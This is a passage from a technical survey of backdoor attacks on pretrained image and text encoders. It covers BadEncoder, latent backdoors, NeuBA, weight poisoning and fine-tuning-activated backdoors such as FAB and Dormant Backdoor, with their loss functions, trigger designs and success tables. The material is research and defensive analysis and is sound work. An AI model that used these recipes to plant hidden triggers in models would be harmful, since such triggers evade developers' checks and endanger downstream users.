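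These tests show that the target images can differ considerably in quality and origin from the developer's. They do not show that the trigger works as a physical object, because the photographs were only of the target class. Gu and colleagues used a real Post-it note as a trigger, but Yao and colleagues do not report attaching a printed trigger to a sign or a face.

### BadEncoder: attacking an encoder that has no classes

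Many public encoders were never part of a classifier because they were trained by self-supervised learning, which uses images without labels. One common method, contrastive learning, makes randomly cropped, blurred or recoloured copies of each image. It trains the encoder to produce similar feature vectors for copies of the same image and dissimilar vectors for copies of different images. To plant a latent backdoor in such an encoder, an attacker would first have to add a classifier trained on labelled images.

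Jia and colleagues alter the encoder directly. Their attacker has a clean encoder f, a collection of unlabelled images, and at least one picture of the target class, which they call a reference input. The trigger e can be as simple as a white square. The attacker copies f and trains the copy, f′, to minimise

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, both normally set to 1. The three terms use cosine similarity, s, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower when they do not. Writing x for an unlabelled image, x ⊕ e for the same image with the trigger, and r for a reference input, the terms are:

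- L₀ = −average of s(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r)), which falls as triggered images and reference inputs get more similar features
- L₁ = −average of s(f′(r), f(r)), which falls as the altered encoder treats reference inputs more like the clean encoder does
- L₂ = −average of s(f′(x), f(x)), which falls as the altered encoder treats ordinary images more like the clean encoder does

L₀ alone would not be enough, because training could minimize it by moving the reference input's features towards those of the triggered images. The student might then put both in a class other than the attacker's target. L₁ prevents this by keeping the reference input's features roughly where they were. L₂ preserves the student's accuracy on ordinary images.

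Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. Length doesn't affect the label from a linear head without biases, since doubling a feature vector doubles every class's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. It also doesn't affect the label from a CLIP classifier that compares images with sentences, because that comparison uses cosine similarity too. The label from a head with biases or several layers can depend on length, so a perfect L₀ would not guarantee the same label.

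In practice the attack worked well on more complicated heads. In the main experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a small encoder, ResNet-18, on the unlabelled pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They planted a backdoor in it, then used its features to train a head with two hidden layers on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The target class was "truck", and the trigger covered about a tenth of each picture. They then removed each loss term in turn:

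| Encoder | Student's clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.14% | 10.38% |
| Backdoored with all three terms | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Backdoored without L₀ | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| Backdoored without L₁ | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| Backdoored without L₂ | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Jia and colleagues count all triggered test images, including those that really show trucks, so a rate of about 10% means the attack had no effect. Removing L₀ makes the attack fail because nothing then links the trigger to the target. Removing L₂ also makes it fail, which is more surprising because L₂ is meant to preserve accuracy. Without L₂, the encoder becomes so much worse that the student misclassifies the reference input and assigns the triggered images to the same wrong class.

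The attack succeeded between 95% and 99.7% of the time across six combinations of pretraining data and student task. It usually changed clean accuracy by less than a percentage point, but the backdoored encoder raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points when the task was reading house numbers from street photographs. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training happened to improve the features for these cluttered images.

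The attacker's unlabelled images do not have to resemble the encoder's original training data. With 10,000 photographs of food, the attack's success rate was 93.27% for German road signs, 84.80% for house numbers and 98.15% for STL-10. One encoder could also carry backdoors for three classes of the same task, each with its own trigger and a success rate above 99.7%. With backdoors for three different tasks, the rates were between 93% and 100%.

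### Google's encoder and CLIP

Jia and colleagues then attacked two public encoders. Google had trained one on ImageNet without labels, and the other was the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs. They altered Google's encoder using 1% of ImageNet's training images. CLIP's training data was not available, so they used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 instead. For each target class, they used one reference input from the internet.

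In the table below, each cell gives the figure for the clean encoder first and for the backdoored one second:

| Encoder and type of classifier | Task | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, trained head | German road signs | 76.53% → 78.42% | 5.47% → 98.93% |
| Google, trained head | STL-10 objects | 95.66% → 95.68% | 10.24% → 99.99% |
| Google, trained head | House numbers | 72.55% → 73.77% | 32.28% → 99.93% |
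| CLIP, trained head | German road signs | 82.36% → 82.14% | 5.37% → 99.33% |
| CLIP, trained head | STL-10 objects | 97.09% → 96.69% | 10.00% → 99.81% |
| CLIP, trained head | House numbers | 70.60% → 70.27% | 20.79% → 99.99% |
| CLIP, sentences | German road signs | 29.83% → 29.84% | 1.96% → 99.82% |
| CLIP, sentences | STL-10 objects | 94.60% → 92.80% | 10.08% → 99.96% |
| CLIP, sentences | House numbers | 11.73% → 11.16% | 53.55% → 100.00% |

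The results with trained heads are strong evidence that the attack works on large encoders. The results for classifiers that use sentence vectors are more mixed. On house numbers, the clean classifier barely beat guessing among ten digits and already put over half of the triggered images in the target class. Nobody would deploy such a classifier, so the 100% success rate on it is weak evidence that the attack works. STL-10 is a more realistic case, and there the backdoor lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. These classifiers have no training step that could adapt to small changes in the features, because the sentence vectors are fixed.

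Newer encoders are also vulnerable. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted BadEncoder and six other backdoors in a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, pretrained on ImageNet without labels. When they trained linear heads on its features without any defence, the seven attacks had an average success rate of 99.18%. Some of the seven poison the encoder's training data instead of altering its weights.

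### The student must recognise the reference input

These high success rates depend on a condition that the attacker cannot check directly. The attack makes triggered images resemble the reference input, so they get whatever label the student gives that picture. In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues assumed that the student classified the reference input correctly. They also tested what happens when it does not, using three pictures of trucks from the internet:

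| Reference input | Did the student recognise it as a truck? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First truck | Yes | 99.73% |
| Second truck | No | 11.64% |
| Third truck | No | 0.23% |
| All three together | Only the first | 99.24% |

The third truck's 0.23% is well below the 10% of test images that show trucks, so the trigger must have moved nearly all the real trucks out of their correct class. A failed attack of this kind can still make the student misclassify triggered images, but it does not produce the label the attacker wanted.

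Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack works as long as the student classifies at least one reference input correctly. Their evidence is one set of three pictures, and the loss function does not guarantee this result. If the features of the reference inputs stay fixed, L₀ is lowest when the features of triggered inputs point in the average direction of all three. That direction may lie in another class if the features of the misclassified pictures are far from those of the correctly classified one.

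More reference inputs should still improve the attacker's chances. The student classified about 76% of ordinary test images correctly. If it recognised each internet picture with that probability, independently of the others, it would recognise at least one of three about 99% of the time. If the true probability were one in three, as in this small sample, it would do so about 70% of the time. The attacker could also train a practice student on similar classes and discard any picture it misclassifies.

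Latent backdoors depend on the student's accuracy in a similar way. Yao and colleagues argue that a triggered input should be classified as the target class about as often as the student correctly classifies genuine members of that class. The attack depends less on any one picture, because when φ is averaged over dozens of target images, a single unusual photograph has little effect on it.

### What the attacker must know about the task

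Both attacks require the student to have the target class, and this affects how researchers test defences. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) adapted encoders with BadEncoder backdoors to several new datasets. Some of these lacked the target class, so the class and pictures of it from the pretraining data had to be added before the attack's success could be measured.

Besides knowing the target class, the attacker must know more about the task for a latent backdoor than for BadEncoder, because they need labelled examples of similar classes and must predict which layers the developer will freeze.

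Jia and colleagues write that latent backdoors need a large labelled dataset, which may be unavailable, but Yao and colleagues reached 100% in their face experiments with four images of each non-target person. An attacker could easily collect that many for a well-known task such as recognising faces or road signs. It would be harder for a factory's private defect categories, because an outsider may have no examples of the other classes and may not know what they are.

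Jia and colleagues also compared BadEncoder directly with the latent backdoor. They built a labelled classifier on a self-supervised encoder and planted a latent backdoor in it, using half of the test images from the student's non-target classes. The latent backdoor's success rate was 12.63% on road signs, 24.16% on house numbers and 12.77% on STL-10, while BadEncoder exceeded 98% on all three. However, they gave the latent backdoor only one target image. Yao and colleagues used up to 50 in their strongest tests, and their success rates with one image ranged from 46.6% to 92.4%. The comparison therefore shows that latent backdoors transfer poorly to this kind of encoder when target images are scarce, but it provides little evidence of how they perform on the labelled teachers for which Yao and colleagues designed them.

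### Less visible triggers and more general targets

A white square in the corner of every triggered image is easy for a person to notice. Attackers had already developed subtler triggers for ordinary classifiers, such as slight warping or a colour filter, but *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) found that these worked less well than the white square in BadEncoder. The paper attributes this to contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give an image and its altered copies similar features. A trigger that resembles one of those alterations therefore has little effect on the features.

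Later attacks design the trigger for the encoder. *DSBA* (2026) dynamically generates triggers that are meant to be hard to detect by eye or from the image's statistics or frequency content. The attacker doesn't know the student's task but still directs triggered images towards a chosen region of the feature space.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, used a single target image instead of a target class. They attacked encoders that supply the visual input of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary text. Developers of these models often keep the encoder frozen. Because the output is text, the attack does not depend on the developer including a particular class.

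Their attacker first freezes the clean encoder f and looks for a faint pattern Δ, with a strict limit on how much it can change any pixel, that minimises

−average of cos(f(x ⊕ Δ), f(x*)),

where x* is the target image. The attacker then keeps Δ fixed and trains the encoder to bring the features of triggered images still closer to f(x*). As in a latent backdoor, calculating the trigger first means that the weights need to change less. A second part of the training keeps the encoder's behaviour normal on clean images.

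This is a harder target than a class label. A classifier may use 512 features for each image, while a vision-language model can receive more than 40,000 numbers, and the attacker wants to control details such as colours and background. Liu and Zhang nevertheless report that the attack produced the intended false descriptions more than 99% of the time. The attacker needed the clean encoder, the target image and a set of other images, but no information about the language model or its uses. The other images could differ from the encoder's training data.

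### Keeping the target class when the whole encoder changes

The attack in *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) works when the developer fine-tunes the whole network, but the attacker again needs to know a good deal about the task. They must anticipate the general type of task and the meaning of the target class, and collect labelled surrogate data that matches both. For a student that detects pneumonia, for example, they might use public chest X-rays.

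The attacker fine-tunes ten practice students on this surrogate data. They then calculate one faint trigger that makes all ten predict the target class but has little effect on the original teacher. Next, they train the encoder on the new task with both clean and triggered examples, so that the backdoor shares features with the task. Finally, they train the released teacher to suppress its response to the trigger. The response returns when the developer fine-tunes the model on clean data. The attack was unreliable with one practice student, and the benefit of adding more levelled off at around five.

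Jin and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 adapted to sort satellite images into 45 kinds of scene, with "parking lot" as the target class. After full fine-tuning, their attack succeeded 87.05% of the time, compared with 2.26% for a latent backdoor. Yao and colleagues would have predicted the latent backdoor's low success rate, since their method relies on frozen layers.

They also tested the attack when the attacker and the developer use different datasets of satellite pictures. Here they counted a success only if the trigger changed the student's prediction to the target class for an image that did not belong to it. By this stricter measure, the attack succeeded 87.46% of the time with ResNet-50 and 48.91% with CLIP, while latent backdoors succeeded less than 1% of the time with either model.

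The choice of measure can change the result considerably. On a two-class tumour-detection task using tissue images from an unseen hospital, the latent backdoor on ResNet-50 scored 57.02% by the usual measure but 1.89% by the stricter one, because the student already put most of the images counted by the usual measure in the target class without the trigger.

The attack could still fail when the attacker correctly predicted the target class but not what its images would look like. In another test, the attacker used photographs of house numbers as surrogate data and chose the digit 2 as the target. When the developer fine-tuned the encoder on house numbers, the attack succeeded 45.22% of the time by the stricter measure. When the developer used handwritten digits instead, the student had the same ten classes and 99.39% clean accuracy, but the success rate was 0.04%.

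## Backdoors planted without knowing the new task

Latent backdoors and BadEncoder fail if the student lacks the class that the attacker predicted. An attacker can avoid this prediction by tying the trigger to a feature vector instead of a class. They pick an arbitrary vector, train the encoder to produce it for any input that contains the trigger, and publish the encoder. The developer's new head gives every vector some label, including this one. The attacker does not know the label in advance but can find it by sending the finished student a few triggered inputs.

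*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) calls this a neuron-level backdoor attack, or NeuBA. It works on text and image encoders.

### An extra pretraining task

The attacker continues the encoder's ordinary pretraining, such as filling in missing words, and adds a second task. If tᵢ is the i-th trigger and vᵢ the vector chosen for it, and squared distance measures the error, the combined loss is

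L = L_pretraining + Σᵢ average of ‖f(x ⊕ tᵢ) − vᵢ‖².

The first term keeps the encoder useful on ordinary inputs, and the second moves its outputs for triggered inputs towards their vectors. Neither term uses the student's classes or examples of them.

According to *LMSanitator* (2023), other attacks of this type have the same two-part structure. In a BERT classifier, the attacker usually fixes the features of the special token at the start of each text, because the head takes those as input. For tasks that label every word, such as finding names, the attacker fixes the features of all the ordinary tokens.

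Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, used cosine similarity to measure how trigger words change BERT's features. The same text with and without the trigger words had a similarity of 0.97 in a clean BERT but only 0.08 in a backdoored one. Two different texts that both contained the trigger had a similarity of 0.99 in the backdoored model, compared with 0.69 for two texts without it. The trigger therefore replaces nearly all the information about the text that the head would otherwise receive.

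Triggered inputs all have nearly the same features, so almost any head gives them the same label. This is the collision argument with an arbitrary point in feature space in place of the features of a genuine stop sign. The developer's clean data may contain nothing near that point, so training does not directly determine which label the head gives it.

### Why opposite vectors help

With a single trigger, the student might assign a label the attacker does not want, so Zhang and colleagues use several triggers with contrasting vectors. The simplest case is a pair of opposite vectors, v and −v, and a linear head with two classes, "spam" and "not spam". Let d be the head's "spam" weights minus its "not spam" weights, and let c be the same difference between the biases. The student classifies v as spam when d·v + c is positive, and −v as spam when −d·v + c is positive. The two vectors get different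 labels whenever |d·v| > |c|.

The table below uses v = (1, 1) and three possible heads:

| Head | d | c | Gap for (1, 1) | Gap for (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, −0.3) | 0.1 | 0.6: spam | −0.4: not spam |
| B | (−0.6, 0.2) | 0.1 | −0.3: not spam | 0.5: spam |
| C | (0.8, −0.3) | 0.7 | 1.2: spam | 0.2: spam |

With heads A and B, the attacker has one trigger for each label, but the two triggers swap labels between the heads. With head C, the bias c is so large that both triggers produce "spam", so neither would get a spammer's message through the filter. Longer vectors make this less likely because they increase d·v but leave c unchanged.

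Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) chose opposite vectors in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* because the attacker cannot see the head's weights or biases, and reversing the vector is the best available way to reverse the scores.

The head's random starting weights can determine which label each trigger produces. Suppose a new head has 768 input features, zero biases, and weights that start with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice for BERT. If every feature is 1, the initial difference between two labels' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.02 × √2 × √768, or 0.78, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Training changes this difference, but two developers who use the same data and different random seeds could still end up with opposite labels for the same trigger.

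### Reaching more than two classes

Opposite vectors also help when there are more than two classes. If a linear head has no biases, negating a vector reverses the order of the head's scores, so the class that ranked last for v ranks first for −v. Each pair therefore reaches two different classes, but other pairs may reach the same two. The attacker can never reach more classes than they have triggers.

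Shen and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the vectors. One starts with 768 values of −1 and changes them to 1 an eighth at a time, which gives nine vectors. The other divides the features into three blocks and sets each block to all 1 or all −1, which gives eight vectors in four opposite pairs. They planted each set in BERT ten times and measured the average share of the student's classes that at least one trigger reached. The last column shows the share that eight triggers would reach if each got a random label, for comparison:

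| Student's task | Classes | Gradual vectors | Opposite pairs | Eight random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News topics | 4 | 75% | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 90% | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 67.8% | 61% |

The opposite pairs did about as well as random labels or slightly better. The gradual vectors did worse, probably because neighbouring vectors agree on seven eighths of their features and tend to get the same label. Doubling the number of triggers to 16 raised the shares on the nine-class task to 82% for opposite pairs and 58% for gradual vectors. Even with 16 opposite-pair triggers, the attacker would fail to reach a particular class about one time in six.

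### How often the triggers work

Zhang and colleagues tested NeuBA on three text tasks and three image tasks, and concluded that its triggers controlled the students' predictions well in both fields. NeuBA was less reliable in later tests on text encoders.

Shen and colleagues tested the NeuBA model that accompanied the 2021 preprint of *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. They put one of its six triggers, all mathematical symbols, at the beginning of each text. One symbol succeeded 98.7% of the time, but the other five ranged from 6.5% to 29.8%. The average was 31.0%, compared with 78.3% when Shen and colleagues planted the same symbols with their own method. They had an interest in showing that their attack was better, but Zhao and colleagues, who were testing a defence, found a similar difference. The table gives attack success rates on nine tasks after fine-tuning, and includes a clean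 BERT for comparison:

| Task | Clean BERT | NeuBA | Shen and colleagues, gradual vectors | Shen and colleagues, opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, 2 classes | 8.0% | 75.9% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Full film reviews | 9.3% | 11.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Offensive posts (OLID) | 30.9% | 87.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Abusive posts (Twitter) | 7.4% | 26.9% | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| Enron spam | 0.4% | 31.5% | 58.6% | 35.4% |
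| Ling-Spam | 4.1% | 40.9% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Film-review sentences, 5 classes | 25.3% | 74.5% | 100% | 100% |
| AG News topics | 5.6% | 34.8% | 78.0% | 91.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 12.1% | 23.8% | 80.1% | 95.4% |

NeuBA averages 45% across the nine tasks, and the other two attacks average about 90%. On full film reviews, NeuBA does barely better than no backdoor. Clean accuracy would not have revealed any of the attacks, since it stayed within about 2.3 points of the clean model's on every task.

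The methods differ mainly in how they preserve normal behaviour. Shen and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the clean encoder and train the altered one to match the copy's features on clean text, rather than repeating the original pretraining task. On triggered text, they also train it to match the copy on every token except the one they are attacking. This may explain part of the advantage, but neither comparison isolates its effect from other differences in training.

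Text length also matters, because one trigger has less influence among hundreds of words. Shen and colleagues therefore count how many copies of the trigger they must insert to change the label. For Amazon reviews, which average 99 words, the meaningless string "uw" needed 1.07 copies on average, or about 1% of the characters. For Ling-Spam emails, which average 884 words, five similar strings needed 6.17 copies.

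### What the developer's training changes

All these text students were fully fine-tuned, a case the collision argument does not cover. The planted vector can survive because fine-tuning usually changes a text encoder only slightly. When the developer fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, most of Shen and colleagues' triggers stayed effective until the dataset reached about 128,000 examples, and 512,000 neutralised the attack. Repeating a smaller dataset 25 times weakened the attack much less. However, when Jin and colleagues retested NeuBA on image encoders in 2026, it failed under full fine-tuning.

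Batch normalisation is one reason to expect backdoors to be harder to preserve in image models. Its running averages can keep updating even when every weight is frozen, which changes the features of triggered images too. BERT's normalisation depends only on the current input, so it has no running averages.

A higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, can also weaken the planted behaviour in the encoder. The clearest measurements for text come from an earlier attack that requires some knowledge of the task.

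### Poisoned weights for a known text task

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig planted backdoors in BERT for a task and label chosen in advance, such as sentiment classification and the label "positive". Their attacker has either the developer's dataset or labelled data for a similar task. The triggers are rare strings such as "cf" and "bb".

The attacker wants a low poisoning loss L_P, which measures how often triggered texts miss the target label, after the developer has reduced the ordinary training loss L_F. One fine-tuning step with learning rate η changes the poisoning loss by approximately

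−η ∇L_P · ∇L_F,

where ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the developer's training weakens the backdoor. The attacker therefore minimises

L_P + λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_F),

which penalises that conflict. Before this training, the attacker also replaces the trigger's word vector with the average for ten words strongly linked to the target class, which for positive sentiment might include "great" and "amazing". Fine-tuning rarely changes the vector of a word that hardly ever appears in the data.

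Kurita and colleagues measured the share of texts from outside the target class that the trigger moved into it. They inserted one trigger word into film-review sentences, three into offensive posts and 30 into the much longer Enron emails. The last column shows what happened when the developer raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cut the number of examples per step from 32 to 8:

| Task | Attacker's data | Usual fine-tuning | Higher rate, smaller batches |
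|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | The developer's | 100% | 63.1% |
| Sentiment | Proxy (IMDb, Yelp or Amazon) | 100% | 50.0–55.8% |
| Offensive posts | The developer's | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive posts | Proxy (Jigsaw or Twitter) | 96.7–100% | 81.7–91.3% |
| Enron spam | The developer's | 57.8% | Not reported |
| Enron spam | Proxy (Ling-Spam) | 60.5% | Not reported |

The attacker evidently doesn't need the developer's data when a good proxy exists. The spam result with proxy data is less threatening than it appears, because the student model's score on clean emails (macro F1, which weighs both classes equally) fell from 99.0 to 68.8. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam is hard to disguise because its own signals are so strong. The Enron spam task was also the hardest for Shen and colleagues' attack in the 2025 tests.

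Raising the learning rate alone reduced the backdoor's success rate on sentiment from 100% to 65.0%. But a developer who did this would also lose some clean accuracy, and the backdoor remained effective on offensive posts.

Shen and colleagues' backdoor depends much less on the trigger's word vector. When they replaced all the word vectors in their altered BERT with clean ones, it still produced the planted output, because the changes were in the later layers, which had learned to attend unusually strongly to the trigger. Common words also worked as triggers. For Amazon reviews, changing the label took an average of 1.72 copies of "the", 8.40 of "great" and 14.8 of "bad". Fine-tuning for sentiment seems to overwrite how the encoder processes sentiment words but not how it processes irrelevant ones.

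### Newer attacks on text encoders

*BadPre* (2021) also attacks text encoders without assuming a task, but the attacker does not choose any vectors. According to *UOR* (2023), the attacker trains the encoder to fill gaps with random words whenever a text contains the trigger. This disrupts the student without giving the attacker a separate trigger for each label. A two-class task has only one wrong answer, so disruption can still be very effective. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) reports a 99.1% success rate for BadPre on film-review sentences after fine-tuning, with 94.0% clean accuracy.

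A strange word in a sentence is easy to notice, so *SynGhost* (2024) uses several sentence structures as triggers instead of several words. The attacker needs a paraphrasing program to rewrite texts in these structures, which limits the choice of structures and the quality of the writing.

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues used NeuBA or Shen and colleagues' method to plant backdoors in eight families of text model, and only four of 440 attempts failed. The threat therefore extends well beyond the original BERT. They also found that success depends heavily on the method, so NeuBA's results alone are a poor guide to how dangerous this kind of attack is.

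A generative language model with a classification head is probably vulnerable to the same attack, because the attacker could fix the features of the last token, which the head reads. Shen and colleagues' attack also worked on a BERT student that averaged the features of all its tokens, which suggests that the choice of token is not critical. But the success rates above were measured on much smaller models and may not hold for models with billions of parameters.

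### What the attacker gives up

One altered encoder can affect student models for tasks that did not exist when the encoder was published, but the attacker must find each student model and test the triggers on it. A later attack called Dormant Backdoor reportedly also needs no knowledge of the task.

For a spam filter, the attacker can find a working trigger with little effort by sending triggered messages to their own account and seeing which ones arrive. Two opposite triggers will often be enough, since the attacker needs only the one that produces "not spam". Shen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an email provider builds its filter on the altered model. They also published clearly labelled backdoored models on Hugging Face, and the company confirmed that the threat was serious.

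Being unable to choose which label a trigger produces is a greater disadvantage when the attacker cannot see the student model's output. Someone trying to get past a company's internal fraud check, for example, may have one attempt and no way to learn which label a trigger produces. Kurita and colleagues' attack, which targets a chosen label, suits this case better if the attacker has guessed the task correctly. Choosing the target also helps when the task has many classes, because otherwise there may be no trigger for the class the attacker wants.

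## Whether further training removes the backdoor or activates it

Fine-tuning the teacher's own layers changes the weights that hold the backdoor. This destroys some backdoors. Since 2022, however, researchers have built others that stay inactive until the developer fine-tunes the downloaded teacher on clean data.

### Fine-tuning below the planted layer

Yao and colleagues tested fine-tuning as a defence against their own latent backdoor. They planted it at layer 14 of a 16-layer face-recognition model and varied how many layers the developer froze. The attack success rate fell to 0% when the developer trained any layer before the 14th.

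The feature collision at layer 14 depends on all the weights up to that layer, so training an earlier layer disturbs it, and the developer's clean data does not restore it.

Later experiments support this. In *Hibernated Backdoor*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2022) adapted a ResNet-34 and found that the latent backdoor's success rate fell sharply as they trained more layers. The 2.26% that Jin and colleagues measured after full fine-tuning is about chance level for 45 classes.

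The developer doesn't know which layer the attacker used, so the safest choice is to train them all. But when data are scarce, the student tends to overfit, because a small set of photographs cannot determine so many weights. In the face model, layer 14 alone connects about 25,000 inputs to 4,096 outputs, which takes roughly 100 million weights, whereas a new head for 65 people has about 270,000. Yao and colleagues saw the student's accuracy drop as they trained more layers on the same dataset.

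As a compromise, they suggest estimating the earliest layer that a practical attacker could use and choosing the layers to train accordingly. The developer could do this by trying the attack on the downloaded teacher. But the estimate might be wrong, because an attacker with more data and computing power might be able to use an earlier layer.

### What clean training leaves in place

Fine-tuning is less reliable against backdoors that don't depend on such a precise match. The developer's training reduces only the loss on clean examples, and a model can improve on those without changing its response to the trigger. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked the loss on both clean and triggered examples while fine-tuning models with four kinds of backdoor. The models often stayed in a "backdoor region", where the trigger still works, even after fine-tuning on all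 the available clean data.

Ning and colleagues found that fine-tuning more layers weakened three older attacks, including BadNets, but did not eliminate them. They fine-tuned each model for 15 passes over a tenth of the clean training data. Triggered inputs still reached the target class 43–63% of the time when they trained only the fully connected layers at the end, and 19–23% of the time when they trained the whole network.

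### Fine-tuning as the switch

An attacker can also try to make the developer's training turn the backdoor on. Suppose triggered images fall into the target class whenever a certain weight is greater than 2. The attacker releases the teacher with this weight at 1.8, so the trigger does nothing when someone tests it. The backdoor starts working if the developer's training raises the weight to 2.3, but stays off if training lowers it to 1.5. The attacker cannot choose the developer's data, so they need some idea of which way training on it will move the weights.

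Ning and colleagues tried to tie that direction to the backdoor. Their attacker repeats three steps:

1. Train the model on clean images.
2. Change the weights so that the gradient from a clean image reveals more about the gradient from its triggered copy, which carries the target label. The measure of this relationship is called mutual information.
3. Train the model on triggered images with their correct labels, which turns the backdoor off.

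This method is meant to make an update from clean images also teach the model the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues had earlier penalised conflicting gradients so that fine-tuning would not erase their backdoor. High mutual information between the clean and backdoor gradients does not guarantee that they point the same way, so the evidence that this method works is empirical.

On handwritten digits, the backdoor's success rate rose from 0.16% to 98.22% after fine-tuning on clean images. It reached 90–99% on three harder ten-class datasets, and stayed stable or rose as the developer trained more layers. However, the attacker had data similar to the developer's, and the developer kept the model's original classes. These experiments show that clean training can activate a backdoor, but not that the backdoor survives a new task and a new head.

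Ning and colleagues also made a version that activates only when fine-tuned on particular data, in this case digits with white borders. The success rate was 99.84% when all the fine-tuning data were such digits and 4.97% when 40% were. A company that fine-tunes the model on ordinary data to check for hidden behaviour would therefore miss the backdoor.

*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) introduced a related attack on language models called FAB, which needs no trigger in the input because fine-tuning itself makes the model misbehave on ordinary requests. The attacker repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for 50 steps and adjusts the original so that the copy misbehaves. The training loss also keeps the released model close to a clean one, and it rewards misbehaviour when random noise is added to the weights, so that the attack depends less on one exact sequence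 of updates.

In one test, the attacker wanted the model Phi-2 to mention "McDonald" in its answers. The model did so in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning and in 44–65% after fine-tuning on code, mathematics or medical questions. Fine-tuning on general instructions raised the rate to only 0.6%, probably because those examples directly taught the model to answer normally.

FAB's success rates varied widely, although Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as robust to the developer's choices. With Llama 3.2 1B, full fine-tuning gave success rates of 12.7–43.6% on the three specialised datasets, while LoRA gave 0.2–8.8%. Doubling the learning rate reduced success rates to 2.3% or less. The developer in these tests also kept the model's output layer, so the results provide little evidence about how the attack would perform with a new classification head.

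### Dormant Backdoor

In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied simulated fine-tuning to image models. They claim that their attacker does not need to know the developer's task, because fine-tuning changes weights in similar ways whatever the dataset. They also argue that a common concept such as "dog" has similar features across datasets, which gives the attacker a stable target. They present both claims as empirical observations but report no direct measurements of either.

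The attack has an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop predicts what the developer's training will do to the released weights θ. Starting from θ₀ = θ, it takes k steps on the attacker's own labelled images:

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − α∇ℓ(M(x; θᵢ₋₁), y).

Here M(x; θ) is the output of the model with weights θ, α is the simulated learning rate, and the final weights θₖ stand in for the student. The outer loop then adjusts both the released weights θ and a faint trigger Δ to minimise

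L = ℓ(M(x + Δ; θₖ), t) + 1.5 ℓ(M(x; θₖ), y) + 15 KL(P(x; θ꜀) ‖ P(x; θ)).

- The first term, the lethality loss, makes the simulated student put triggered images in the target class t.
- The second, the utility loss, keeps the simulated student accurate on clean images.
- The third, the stealth loss, compares the released model's class probabilities with those of the clean model, whose weights are θ꜀. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

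The first two terms depend on θ through the simulated training. With a single simulated step, the gradient of the lethality loss with respect to θ is

(I − αH)∇ℓₜ(θ₁),

where ℓₜ is the lethality loss as a function of the student's weights, I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of the developer's loss. The term αH accounts for how a change in the released weights would change the next training step. FAB leaves it out to save computation.

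None of the three terms directly penalises the released model for responding to the trigger, because the stealth loss uses only clean images. The reported success rates before fine-tuning are nevertheless close to zero. In the main test, Li and colleagues planted the backdoor in CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, using only ImageNet. The developer then adapted the model with LoRA, normally using 16 images per class:

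| Developer's dataset | Clean accuracy with a clean teacher | Clean accuracy with the backdoor | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 96.26% | 95.64% | 0.13% | 99.16% |
| Flowers102 | 90.63% | 88.86% | 0.11% | 99.19% |
| Food101 | 84.88% | 85.23% | 0.61% | 99.63% |
| Oxford Pets | 92.36% | 92.03% | 0.12% | 99.58% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 75.56% | 76.71% | 0.24% | 99.67% |

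These are the strongest results so far for a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, but the developer's training was fairly gentle. BadCLIP, an older attack that is not designed to be activated by fine-tuning, still succeeded 74–98% of the time after the same training, and BadNets succeeded 4–64% of the time.

The backdoor also worked with other training methods, with a success rate of 96.50% after full fine-tuning and 94–99% after tuning only the biases, the normalisation layers or the prompts. However, the default result in that comparison matches the result of an easier test on Caltech101, in which the attacker used half of the dataset's classes and the developer used the other half. The 96.50% therefore does not appear to come from an attacker who had only ImageNet.

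On the same easier test, removing the simulated fine-tuning reduced the final success rate only from 99.52% to 94.32%, but raised the rate before fine-tuning from 0.28% to 84.95%. The simulation therefore seems to matter much more for hiding the backdoor than for making it survive. This weakens the claim that the attack succeeds because it exploits universal patterns in fine-tuning.

### Poison-then-Hide

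Jin and colleagues make a narrower claim for Poison-then-Hide. The attacker prepares for an expected type of task and target class so that the backdoor survives full fine-tuning.

The attacker first fine-tunes ten practice students, F₁ to F₁₀, and looks for a trigger Δ that minimises

−log(1 − p(t | x + Δ)) + 2 × average of ℓ(Fₖ(x + Δ), t).

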